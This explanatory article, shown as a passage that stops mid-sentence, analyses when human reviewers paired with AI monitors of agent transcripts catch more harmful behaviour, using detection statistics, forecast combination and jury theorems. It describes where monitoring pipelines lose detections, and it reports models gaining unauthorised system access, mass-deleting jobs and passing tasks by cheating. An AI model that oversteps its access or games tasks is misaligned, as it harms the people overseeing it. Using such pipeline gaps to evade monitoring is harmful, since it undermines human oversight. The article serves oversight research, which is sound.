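# When combining AI monitors with human reviewers improves detection

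## What does it mean for a human and an AI monitor together to beat either alone?

Organisations that look for a few important cases among many unimportant ones often use a computer program and a person together. Radiology clinics do this with screening X-rays, and AI companies do it with the logs of their own systems. The program, called an AI monitor, is a classifier or language model that reads cases and scores or flags the suspect ones. The person reviews some or all of the same cases. Ideally, each catches what the other overlooks. Sometimes this works, but sometimes the pair does worse than the program alone. The problem is older than AI, since statisticians have long asked when jurors, or rival forecasts, do better together than apart.

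AI companies now give AI agents much of their internal work, including safety research and training new models. The agents write code and run commands with little supervision, and each leaves a transcript of its actions. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes how these transcripts are reviewed after the agent has acted. A separate model reads them and flags suspicious activity, then human reviewers judge whether it is concerning and decide how to respond.

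Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, read in full only a small fraction of the transcripts its AI monitors flag. The company said in its February 2026 risk report that its monitor for internal coding work raised roughly 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common sources of false alarms, and a summarising tool condensed the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 transcripts. According to Anthropic's risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, by April the monitors were flagging about 1% of the traffic they checked, a later stage was discarding 95% of one monitor's flags, and researchers were reading around 50 transcripts a week. It is not obvious how much those 50 readings add, or how to find out.

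### Hits, misses and false alarms

The basic measures come from signal detection theory, which radar researchers did much to develop. A target case is one that truly has the property the search is for; here, a transcript that records harmful behaviour. The base rate is the share of all cases that are target cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 transcripts are target cases, a base rate of 1%, and that a monitor sorts them like this:

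| | Target cases | Harmless cases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful transcripts that the monitor flags. If it flags 80 of 100, the rate is 80% and the other 20 are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags. If it flags 495 of 9,900, the rate is 5%. Even at that rate, only about one in seven flagged transcripts is harmful, because harmless transcripts outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1.

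Most monitors give each case a score, and someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which the monitor flags a case. Lowering the threshold catches more target cases but raises more false alarms. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A detector that flags cases at random has a diagonal ROC curve, because it flags target and harmless cases at the same rate. The better the detector, the further its curve lies above that diagonal.

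The sensitivity index, d′ ("d-prime"), compresses the curve into one number. It is the distance between a detector's average score on target cases and its average score on harmless ones, in standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a single point on the ROC curve is enough to calculate it:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left. For the monitor in the table, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.05) is −1.645, so d′ is about 2.49. At that d′, a strict threshold with a false-alarm rate of 1% would give a detection rate of 56%, and a loose one with a false-alarm rate of 10% would give 89%. These settings differ only in their threshold, so the monitor separates harmful from harmless equally well at all of them.

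The same arithmetic applies to a human reviewer, whose "score" is an impression of how suspicious a case looks and whose threshold can shift with tiredness or with what they expect to find. Real scores rarely follow perfect bell curves, so d′ is an approximation, but it is good enough to use.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector labels correctly, is the most familiar measure, but it works poorly when the targets are rare. The monitor in the table has an accuracy of just under 95%, while a program that never flagged anything would reach 99%.

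Base rates can be far below 1%. In September 2026, Anthropic described a search of its records for incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those, and the search again found the four incidents the company already knew about. Even if each incident had filled a hundred transcripts, a program that labelled all 481 million harmless would have been right more than 99.9999% of the time. A second stage that wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless transcripts would have sent about 9,200 of them on for further review.

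### Who sees what, and who decides

In independent review, the person and the monitor judge the same case without seeing each other's output. A rule fixed in advance then determines the final decision. It might flag a case if either did, only if both did, or if their average score passes a threshold.

"Independent" here means only that the human and the AI judge each case without seeing the other's output. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) begins its mathematical treatment by assuming that, once the truth about a case is fixed, the human's verdict carries no information about the AI's. The paper links this assumption to an idealised setting in which neither has access to the other's output. But keeping the outputs separate does not guarantee that the assumption holds. Two reviewers in separate rooms can both miss the same tumour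 because it is faint.

In sequential review, one of the two judges a case after seeing the other's output. Usually the monitor goes first, and the person makes the final decision after seeing both the case and the monitor's verdict. Most of what researchers know about human-AI teams concerns this arrangement. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that a human made the final decision after receiving input from the AI in more than 95% of the systems in its collection of experiments.

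With routed review, the AI's score determines which cases a person sees. The person decides those cases, and the monitor's decision not to flag the others is final. Both Anthropic pipelines work this way. They are also sequential for the few transcripts that reach a researcher, because the researcher knows that a monitor flagged the transcript as suspicious and may first have read a summary that another model wrote.

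A reviewer who sees only the cases the monitor flags can dismiss a flag but cannot catch a case the monitor missed. Adding the reviewer therefore cannot raise the detection rate above what the monitor achieves at the same threshold. But the reviewer can remove false alarms, which may make a lower threshold practical.

A pipeline can also lose detections at every step. Anthropic's February monitor flagged 91% of 187 synthetic transcripts of subtle attacks. If a later filter kept 90% of those (a made-up figure) and the reviewer recognised 90% of what arrived, the whole pipeline would detect about 74%, before counting any transcripts that no monitor reads. GovAI criticises published flag rates because they describe only the first step, and later filters can discard what the monitor caught. It wants companies to report how many synthetic attacks reach a human, and how many of those the human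 escalates. Anthropic reported two real incidents in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted computing jobs en masse. The monitor flagged both, but neither made it through the rest of the pipeline, probably because the second stage concentrates on higher-risk behaviour.

### Better than the human, or better than both

"The team does better" can mean two things. Vaccaro and colleagues use "augmentation" for a combination that beats the human alone, and "synergy" for one that beats both the human alone and the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues express the second condition as two inequalities, which require the final decision to be correct more often than the human's own judgment and more often than the AI's.

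A human-AI team can beat people alone without beating the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an earlier set of experiments that shows this. The experiments covered several tasks, with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for each. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69%. Seeing the prediction improved people's accuracy by 14 points, but using the AI alone would have produced more correct answers.

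On another task, classifying images of birds, people alone reached 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. That is synergy.

The team's score equals the AI's score, minus the cases where the AI was right and the final answer was wrong, plus the cases where the AI was wrong and the final answer was right. For the hotel reviews, people must therefore have introduced more errors than they corrected, by four in every hundred cases. For the birds, corrections outnumbered new errors by 17 in every hundred cases, so people corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. Two tasks cannot establish this hypothesis, though it fits their wider result that, across 106 experiments, the average team beat the human alone but did worse than whichever was better, the human or the AI.

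Augmentation is the natural standard where law, ethics or safety requires a human decision, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge. Where an organisation is free to choose, the standard is synergy, because without it the human or the AI would do at least as well alone.

### Holding the false-alarm rate fixed

The hotel and bird results use accuracy, which is unsuitable when target cases are rare. Detection rates can replace it, but comparing them directly is misleading because any detector catches more if it is allowed to flag more.

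The monitor in the table detects 80% of target cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose the company adds a human reviewer, and the pair detects 88% at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The eight-point gain is not evidence of synergy, because the monitor alone would detect 89% if the company lowered its threshold to allow the same 10% false-alarm rate. The company would then detect slightly more cases without paying for a reviewer.

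A reviewer can also seem weaker than the monitor only because the reviewer flags cases more cautiously. For example, a reviewer might detect 70% of target cases with a false-alarm rate of 2%. When the monitor's threshold is tightened until its false-alarm rate is also 2%, it detects 67%, so the reviewer is the better detector.

A fair comparison measures how much each arrangement detects at the same false-alarm rate. People don't have a threshold that can be set directly, so in practice it is simplest to adjust the monitor's threshold until its false-alarm rate matches that of the person or the pair.

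When reviewers' time is the scarce resource, the comparison should hold fixed the number of cases they read. Suppose they can read 200 of the 10,000 transcripts. If they pick at random, they can expect to see two target cases. If they read the 200 with the highest monitor scores, they will see about 61, along with 139 harmless ones. Almost any working monitor therefore produces augmentation over random reading, so a company that reports only this result tells readers very little. It is more informative to compare the pair with the monitor's top 200 without human review. The reviewers improve on the monitor if they clear most of the 139 harmless transcripts without discarding many of the 61 target cases, or if choosing a different 200 to read would find target cases that the monitor ranked low.

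### Shared errors and influence

Whether a pair passes a fair test depends largely on two things. The first is how often the person and the monitor make the same mistakes. The monitor in the table misses 20 of every 100 target cases, and the cautious reviewer misses 30. If the reviewer also misses all 20 cases that the monitor misses, no way of combining their verdicts will recover them. If they never miss the same case, every target case is caught by at least one of them.

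Cases that both the staff and the monitor miss are also hard to see from inside an organisation. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged on their own, and GovAI replies that this shows little if employees catch only the obvious cases. The comparison would not include a transcript that both had missed.

The second factor is influence, or how much the AI's verdict changes the person's. Independent review removes this influence by design, but the other arrangements usually do not. A reviewer who always defers to the monitor adds nothing, however good their unaided judgment is. The two factors also interact. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found that a strong advantage for the AI can make people less willing to correct it, but that synergy can persist despite some undue deference if human and AI errors differ enough.

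The team also misses problems when the monitor has too little influence on the human reviewers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from the company's training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. Automated monitors flagged environments with defects, such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed these flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

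## How much can a second score add when the two share errors?

Economists studying whether the average of two forecasts would beat the better one worked out how much shared errors reduce the benefit of averaging. The same algebra applies when a human and an AI both score how suspicious a case looks.

### Averaging two forecasts

Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, combined two sets of airline passenger forecasts and found that the combined set could have a lower mean squared error than either original. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, reprint the monthly errors for 1953. The two methods had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, while a plain average of their forecasts had 150.

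Averaging two forecasts cancels error only when one is too high and the other is too low. In July, the first method's forecast was 24 too high and the second's was 10 too low, so their average was only 7 too high. In March, the forecasts were 18 and 24 too low, so their average was 21 too low, midway between the two errors.

More generally, suppose that both forecasts are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of the errors e₁ and e₂, and ρ the correlation between them. If the first forecast gets weight w and the second 1 − w, the combined error is we₁ + (1 − w)e₂, and its variance is

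w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

The last term is the variance that shared errors add. If the two forecasts are equally good and get equal weight, the variance of the combined forecast is (1 + ρ)/2 times that of either one. Combining them halves the variance when ρ is 0, cuts it by a quarter when ρ is 0.5, and leaves it unchanged when ρ is 1.

To find the best weight, differentiate the variance with respect to w and set the result to zero. This gives

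w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

and the variance at that weight is

σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

With the best weight, the combination can't be worse than the better forecast, because one option is to put all the weight on that forecast. A plain average has no such protection. If the worse forecast's errors have r times the spread of the better one's, the average has (1 + r² + 2ρr)/4 times the better one's variance. So equal weighting beats the better forecast only if

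r² + 2ρr < 3

With uncorrelated errors, the worse forecast's errors can have up to 1.73 times the spread of the better one's. The limit falls to 1.30 when ρ is 0.5 and to 1.11 when ρ is 0.8. The airline forecasts were well within the limit, because they were almost equally good and their errors had a correlation of about 0.56.

### From forecasts to detectors

A detector's score can be treated as a noisy forecast of whether a case is a target. Rescale each detector's scores so that target cases score, on average, exactly 1 higher than harmless ones. Since d′ is that gap divided by the spread of the noise, the noise now has a spread of 1/d′. A weighted average of two such scores keeps the gap at 1, so the best combination is the one with the least noise. Putting 1/d₁ and 1/d₂ in place of σ₁ and σ₂ in the minimum variance, and inverting it, gives the d′ of the best combination:

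d′² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the score correlation, which measures how strongly the noise in the two scores is correlated among cases of the same type, target or harmless. The formula assumes that the scores follow bell curves with the same spread and correlation for both types.

It is easier to see what the second detector adds if the formula is rearranged:

d′² = d₁² + (d₂ − ρd₁)² / (1 − ρ²)

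Detector 1 is the AI and detector 2 is a weaker human reviewer, with both scores in standard deviations. Subtracting ρ times the AI's score from the human's removes the noise they share. It also removes ρd₁ of the human score's separation between target and harmless cases, which the AI's score already supplies. The remaining separation, d₂ − ρd₁, is the new information. The human's score gets a positive weight only if d₂ − ρd₁ is positive, which means ρ must be below d₂/d₁.

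Suppose the AI has a d′ of 2.0, the reviewer has a d′ of 1.5, and the organisation accepts a false-alarm rate of 1%. The AI alone detects 37% of target cases and the reviewer alone detects 20%. The table shows the percentage they detect together, first with the best weights and then with a plain sum of the two scores, each measured in its own standard deviations.

| Score correlation (ρ) | Best weights | Equal weights |
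|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 49% | 47% |
| 0.4 | 43% | 41% |
| 0.6 | 39% | 36% |
| 0.75 | 37% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 30% |

With no correlation, the reviewer adds 20 points despite being the weaker detector. The gain falls to about 5 points at ρ = 0.4 and disappears at ρ = 0.75 (1.5 divided by 2.0). With equal weights, it disappears sooner, at about ρ = 0.53. A reviewer's value therefore depends heavily on how strongly the errors of real reviewers and monitors are correlated, which researchers can estimate by comparing the mistakes both make on the same cases.

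In the last row, where ρ = 0.9, the best combination improves again because it gives the human's score a negative weight. Alarming words in a harmless transcript, for example, push both scores up. If the two detectors share nearly all their noise and the reviewer is the weaker one, a high human score mostly reflects that noise. Subtracting a fraction of the human's score from the AI's score then cancels some of the noise.

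Few organisations would want to rely on this weighting. A reviewer's suspicion would make the system less likely to flag a case, which would be hard to explain. The weighting is also sensitive to errors in the estimated correlation. If an organisation sets its weights for a correlation of 0.9 and the true figure is 0.6, the pair detects only 24% of target cases, well below the AI alone.

The same reviewer also adds less to a better AI. If the AI's d′ rises to 3, it detects 75% alone at the same false-alarm rate, and the highest correlation at which the reviewer still gets a positive weight falls from 0.75 to 0.5. At ρ = 0.4, the reviewer's contribution drops from about 5 points to about half a point, because the AI's score already contains most of the information in the reviewer's. If their errors were uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the reviewer would still add about 10 points, bringing detection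 to 85%.

### The trouble with finding the best weights

These formulas take d₁, d₂ and ρ as known, but in practice someone has to estimate them, and economists have had poor results doing this. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, describes large comparisons in which weights that ignored correlation beat weights that accounted for it. The usual explanation is that forecasters estimate correlations badly. In other comparisons, weights that could not go below zero did at least as well as a plain average.

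Simple averages have beaten more sophisticated combinations so often that economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. According to theoretical work cited in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), one explanation is that the best possible gain over equal weights is often so small that errors in estimating the weights more than cancel it. The airline forecasts fit this explanation, since even weights chosen with hindsight would have lowered the mean squared error only from 150.0 to 149.9.

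Liu and Vasnev also used past errors to correct the averaged airline forecast. Its errors came in runs, with forecasts too low in March and April, then too high in every month from May to December. Adding half of the previous month's error to the next forecast cut the mean squared error from 150 to 103, a larger percentage reduction than the second forecast had brought. Feedback about past errors can sometimes remove an error that both forecasts share, which averaging cannot do.

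The estimation problem is probably worse in monitoring, because confirmed target cases are scarce. If an organisation has 30 of them and measures a score correlation of 0.4, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.66. In the example with d′ values of 2.0 and 1.5, the pair would detect 55% of target cases at the low end of that interval, a large gain, and 38% at the high end, hardly any gain.

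A cruder method weights each score by its own d′ and ignores ρ. At a true correlation of 0.4, it detects 42%, compared with 43% for the best weights. It does worse than the AI alone once ρ exceeds about 0.59, so it also needs to be checked on fresh cases. People who combine two opinions in their heads can likewise treat overlapping evidence as separate without noticing, which is called correlation neglect.

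### What disagreement guarantees

Machine-learning researchers have a parallel result for ensembles, which are groups of models whose outputs they combine. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that, for a weighted average of numerical predictions,

ensemble's squared error = average member's squared error − ambiguity

The ambiguity measures how much the members disagree, as the average squared distance between their predictions and the combined one. The two airline forecasts had an average squared error of 192 and an ambiguity of 42, so the squared error of their average was 192 − 42 = 150.

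Since the ambiguity is never negative, the ensemble always does at least as well as its average member, but it can still do worse than its best member. Suppose the true value is 10 and two models predict 6 and 11. Their squared errors are 16 and 1, for an average error of 8.5. The combined prediction is also 8.5, and its squared error is 2.25. That is much lower than the average error but higher than the second model's error of 1. Synergy requires the ambiguity to exceed the gap between the average member's error and the best member's.

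An organisation can calculate the ambiguity by comparing its reviewers' scores with its monitor's on ordinary, unlabelled cases. To find out whether their disagreement is useful, it also needs to measure each one's error, which requires labelled cases. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that an ensemble member can be so inaccurate, or so correlated with the rest, that its best weight is zero. If negative weights are ruled out, a reviewer's best weight is also zero when the correlation between their scores and the AI's reaches d₂/d₁.

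Making the members of an ensemble more different can also make them less accurate. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five neural networks to approximate a simple square wave and held back a different 40 of the 200 training examples from each. The networks had less data to learn from, but their outputs differed more. The ensemble's error was about the same as when every network trained on all 200 examples. In other set-ups, holding back examples raised or lowered the error.

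Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extend this result to many other measures of error. Apart from noise that no model could predict, their decomposition is

expected error = average bias + average variance − diversity

More diversity, meaning more expected disagreement among an ensemble's members, lowers the ensemble's error only if the members' bias and variance stay fixed. Bias is how far a model's typical prediction lies from the best possible one, and variance is how much its predictions change with the training data. In one experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, an ensemble of small networks was much more diverse than an ensemble of larger ones. The ensemble of larger networks still had lower error because each of its networks was better on its own.

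The theory gives a reason to choose a human rather than another copy of the monitor as the second reviewer. Models of the same type share a bias that averaging them doesn't remove, while averaging different types can cancel part of it. A human presumably differs more from a language model than a second language model does, but this doesn't help if the human is much less accurate.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the group is not even guaranteed to beat its average member. Suppose three reviewers vote on a case and one disagrees with the other two. If the majority is right, the vote corrects the dissenter's mistake. If the majority is wrong, the vote discards the only correct answer, and the group does worse than its average member. The amount of disagreement is the same in both cases. Wood and colleagues prove that when verdicts are scored only as right or wrong, no rule for combining them makes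 the effect of diversity independent of the true answers.

### When the AI's quality is uncertain

An organisation that has just installed a new model may have many outputs from it but very few confirmed outcomes. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when using such a model is certain to help. They assume the decision-maker knows how good the human forecasts are and how they correlate with the AI's, but not how closely the AI's forecasts track the true outcomes.

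They start from the human's forecast, scaled to be as accurate as possible, and add a multiple b of the AI's. This changes the expected squared error by

b²V − 2bC

where V is the variance of the AI's forecasts and C is the covariance between those forecasts and the error the human has left. For a small positive b, the second term outweighs the first whenever C is positive. The AI therefore has to be informative about what the human gets wrong. Being informative about the truth is not enough.

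For bell-curve errors, C equals the AI's covariance with the truth, times the share of the variation in human forecasts that is noise, minus the covariance between the human's and the AI's errors. A guarantee has to hold in the worst case the decision-maker considers possible. Let δ be the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and γ the highest plausible covariance between the errors. A positive b is then certain to help if and only if

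γ < δ × (noise share of the human forecasts)

If half the variation in the human forecasts is noise and δ is 0.4, the error covariance has to stay below 0.2 for the guarantee to hold. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any positive δ is enough. If they are positively correlated, the AI has to be better, or the human worse, which Byun and Wilder describe as a move towards automation.

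The result is stricter than the Gaussian formula for detectors, where adding the second score helps at any correlation except exactly d₂/d₁, provided that whoever combines the scores knows every quantity and can use negative weights. It also guarantees only augmentation, since the comparison is with the human alone. An AI much better than the human could easily meet the condition and still do just as well without the human.

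Byun and Wilder tested whether real forecasts have suitable errors. They compared expert forecasts on 181 questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, with those of OpenAI's GPT-5. The human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.963. The combined forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.154, the same as the human forecasts after rescaling. On its face, this is strong evidence that the AI added nothing.

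But the error scale doesn't make sense. The prompts call for probabilities between 0 and 1, and on that scale always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions gives a mean squared error of 0.25. The paper gives 0.514 for the original human forecasts and 0.451 for GPT-5's. Expert forecasters would have to be confidently wrong most of the time to do that badly. It is also strange that GPT-5's error fell to 0.216 when the prompt called for an "unreasonable" prediction in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. Some outcomes or forecasts may be on a different scale from the one in the prompts, or there may be a coding mistake. Either could also distort the 0.963 correlation, so it is not safe to use.

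Even on the right scale, a figure like that would be hard to interpret. Two forecasters might know nothing about a set of events, half of which will happen, and each answer 50%, give or take 10 points of independent noise. If error is the forecast minus the outcome, their errors have a correlation of about 0.96, because both miss each outcome by about 50 points in the same direction. Even if their reasoning didn't overlap at all, averaging their forecasts would help very little, because neither knows anything about the events.

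The second test has no obvious scale problem. People and GPT-5-mini forecast the effect sizes in 43 survey experiments from Time-Sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), and their errors had a correlation of 0.216. Combining the forecasts lowered the mean squared error by about 3%, from 0.00524 for the rescaled human forecasts to 0.00510.

The "unreasonable" prompt made the AI's own forecasts worse here, raising their error from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but it turned the error correlation negative, to −0.338. The combined error fell to 0.00490, about 6% below that of the human forecasts, so the AI improved the combination slightly more despite being less accurate. Of the 12 pairings of prompt and dataset, only this one turned the correlation negative, so prompting does not look like a reliable way to do that. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may share more or fewer errors with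 people.

Weights that work on one topic may not work on another. Byun and Wilder fitted weights on all but one of the TESS topics and tested them on the one left out. For agenda-setting studies, this made almost no difference to the error. For studies of immigration attitudes, the error was 0.00294, against 0.00047 with weights fitted on that topic. An organisation that tunes its weights on one kind of misbehaviour should expect that they may work much less well on another.

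### Is there a simple cut-off?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, propose a single threshold for when adding a second reviewer can help, but their published formulas fail some simple checks. They claim that a pair can beat its better member only if the correlation between the two reviewers' errors is below this threshold. Above it, they say, no rule based on the two answers and the reviewers' confidence can help.

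Their formula for the accuracy of the best possible team is

team accuracy = a + e × Φ((d − κ)/√2)

Here a is the better member's accuracy, e is that member's error rate, and d is the smaller of the two d′ values. The symbol κ is a penalty for correlated errors, which is zero when there is no correlation, and Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point. If two reviewers guess at random and independently, a and e are both 0.5, d and κ are both 0, and Φ(0) is 0.5. The formula then gives an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%, but no way of combining two random guesses can be right 75% of the time.

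The error matters for good reviewers too. If two independent reviewers are each right 80% of the time and half the cases are targets, the Gaussian formula gives the pair an accuracy of 88%, while the paper's formula gives 98%. Here Φ(d/√2) is already the correct accuracy for the pair, so adding a share of it to one reviewer's accuracy, a, counts some correct decisions twice.

The threshold has similar problems. For two equally accurate reviewers, the printed equation reduces to a²/(1 − a). At 80% accuracy this equals 3.2, although a correlation cannot exceed 1, and the accompanying text gives 0.8 instead. Guo and colleagues limit the equation to reviewers who are close to guessing, so 80% is an odd example. They also write that near-perfect reviewers need almost uncorrelated errors, even though both versions of the threshold rise with accuracy.

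The claim that no rule can help above the threshold also conflicts with the standard result. For two equally good detectors, the Gaussian formula becomes d′² = 2d²/(1 + ρ), which is greater than d² whenever ρ is below 1, so combining their scores then always helps, although the gain can be tiny. At a score correlation of 0.95, two reviewers who are each 80% accurate reach 80.3% together.

Guo and colleagues also report data from 4,000 human-AI pairs that classified images. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 points on average over their better member, while those above it gained 0.3 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This supports the idea that pairs with less overlap gain more, but it does not establish a cut-off, because the Gaussian formula, which has none, also predicts large gains at low correlations and very small ones at high correlations. A gain of 0.3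 points may be as good as none to an organisation deciding whether to pay for reviewers, but the overlap at which gains become that small depends on how good the two detectors are.

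## What can two yes-or-no verdicts achieve?

The formulas for combining scores need a number from each reviewer, but many organisations record only whether the monitor flagged a case and whether a person judged it suspicious.

Suppose a human and an AI each vote on every case, and a coin toss settles their disagreements. The pair is right whenever both are right, and half the time when only one is:

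pair's accuracy = P(both right) + ½ P(only the human right) + ½ P(only the AI right)

The human's accuracy is P(both right) + P(only the human right), and the AI's is P(both right) + P(only the AI right). The pair's accuracy is therefore the average of the two. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the human 80%, the pair is right 85% of the time. The correlation between their errors makes no difference, because when their errors overlap more, the cases where both are wrong and the cases where both are right increase equally.

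The average of two numbers can't exceed the higher one, so this pair never achieves synergy. Following the AI's verdict in every disagreement brings accuracy back to 90%, but then the human's vote has no effect. The pair can beat the AI only if its way of settling disagreements is right more often than the AI is in those cases.

A tie-breaker can help less when the two reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same cases. The error correlation, φ, is the correlation between their mistakes, with each verdict scored 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. When φ is 0, the two disagree on 26% of cases, and the AI is right in 69% of those. A perfect tie-breaker would raise the pair's accuracy to 98%. When φ is 0.4, they disagree on only 16% of cases, and the AI is right in 80% of those. A perfect tie-breaker would then raise accuracy to only 93%.

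The tie-breaker has to use something besides the two votes. Reviewers might state how confident they are, or a third reader might decide, as happens in some breast-screening programmes. An organisation might know that its monitor does badly on one kind of transcript and side with the human there. If it cares much more about misses than about false alarms, it can flag every case where the monitor and the human disagree.

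### Flag if either flags, or only if both do

Flagging every disagreement means flagging a case if either reviewer does. This either-rule detects at least as many target cases as either reviewer alone, but it also raises at least as many false alarms. The both-rule, which flags a case only if both reviewers do, raises no more false alarms than either reviewer alone, but it also detects no more target cases.

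Take an AI that detects 80% of target cases with a false-alarm rate of 2%, and a human who detects 70% with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Under the either-rule, the pair misses a target case only if both miss it. If m₁ and m₂ are their miss rates, the chance of that is

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If the errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, of harmful cases, so the pair detects 94%. If φ is 0.4, the second term adds 7.3 percentage points to the share both miss, and detection falls to about 87%. Replacing the miss rates with false-alarm rates in the same formula gives the share of harmless cases that both flag.

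The table compares each rule with the AI working alone. The AI's threshold is set so that it raises as many false alarms as the pair. The comparison assumes that the AI's scores follow bell curves of equal spread for target and harmless cases, and that φ is the same in both groups.

| Rule | φ | Pair's false-alarm rate | Pair detects | AI alone detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either flags | 0 | 6.9% | 94% | 92% |
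| Either flags | 0.4 | 5.7% | 87% | 90.5% |
| Both flag | 0 | 0.1% | 56% | 42% |
| Both flag | 0.4 | 1.3% | 63% | 75% |

The either-rule and the both-rule each beat the AI alone when errors are independent, but do worse than it when the error correlation, φ, is 0.4. Correlation raises the both-rule's detection rate because the two reviewers agree on more target cases. But they also agree on more false alarms, which makes the rule's false alarms 13 times as common, and the AI alone could detect more at that false-alarm rate. The either-rule stops beating the AI at a φ of about 0.13, and the both-rule at about 0.08. Those are low correlations for two reviewers looking at the same evidence.

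Some of the weakness comes from reducing scores to verdicts. With uncorrelated noise, the Gaussian formula gives 98% detection of target cases for the best weighted sum of the two scores, compared with 94% for the either-rule at the same false-alarm rate. When the error correlation φ is 0.4, using scores would hardly help. φ is on a different scale from the score correlation ρ, and in this example a φ of 0.4 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.63 among target cases and 0.8 among harmless ones. The human's d′ is about three-quarters of the AI's, so with that much shared noise the human's score would add almost nothing.

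The either-rule also sets a minimum false-alarm rate. This human alone flags 5% of harmless cases, so the pair will flag at least 5% however strict the AI's threshold is. An organisation that can follow up only 2% of harmless cases would have to get the human to flag less readily before it could use the rule.

Changing the reviewers' thresholds can change whether combining their verdicts works better than using the stronger reviewer alone. In an example from John Daugman's *Combining Multiple Biometrics*, a note on automated identity checks, the stronger of two tests makes 200 errors alone. Accepting a person if either test matches produces 1,099 false accepts and 1 false reject, and requiring both tests to match swaps those counts. Both rules make 1,100 errors in total, five and a half times as many as the stronger test alone.

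The note limits this conclusion to tests set so that each one's false-accept and false-reject rates are equal. Its totals are consistent with 100,000 genuine users and 100,000 impostors. The either-rule makes 1,099 false accepts and 1 false reject. If the stronger test's scores follow bell curves, loosening it until it also made 1,099 false accepts would leave about 5 false rejects. So the either-rule makes far more errors in total than the stronger test at its equal-error setting, but it is the better detector when both have the same false-accept rate.

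### Adding more voters

With three voters, a majority can settle disagreements without a coin toss. The French mathematician Condorcet proved the classic result about majorities in 1785. The theorem, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of each other. Under these assumptions, the majority's accuracy increases with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 100%. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority is right 57% of the time with three voters, 84% with 101 and 99.9% with 1,001.

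The requirement of equal skill matters when an organisation adds people to a good AI. If an AI is right 90% of the time and two people are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right only 87% of the time, even if their errors are independent. The people outvote the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Each person would have to be right 75% of the time for the majority to match the AI alone.

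Ben-Yashar and Nitzan's *Are Two Better than One?* gives a general condition for cases like this one. Adding two voters is sure to help if their combined ideal weight exceeds that of every existing voter. An independent voter who is right with probability p has an ideal weight of log(p/(1 − p)), which is log 9 for the AI and log 3 for a person who is right 75% of the time. Two such people have a combined weight equal to the AI's, so they do not meet the condition.

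A majority vote also helps only if each voter is right more than half the time on the cases that matter. Suppose three reviewers each independently detect 40% of a certain kind of subtle attack. A majority vote would detect only 35% of these attacks. Flagging a case when any of the three reviewers flags it would detect 78%, but would also raise more false alarms. Overall accuracy mostly reflects harmless cases, so good overall accuracy does not justify a majority vote.

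### When the votes are correlated

Krishna Ladha, a political scientist, showed in 1992 that a majority vote still becomes almost certain to be correct as the group grows when votes are correlated, provided the average correlation is low enough. *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) says that most earlier models of correlated votes gave similar results, with moderate dependence slowing the group's approach to certainty but not stopping it.

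That is little comfort to an organisation with three reviewers. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, give a formula for the accuracy of small groups in which every pair of voters has the same correlation. For three voters it simplifies to

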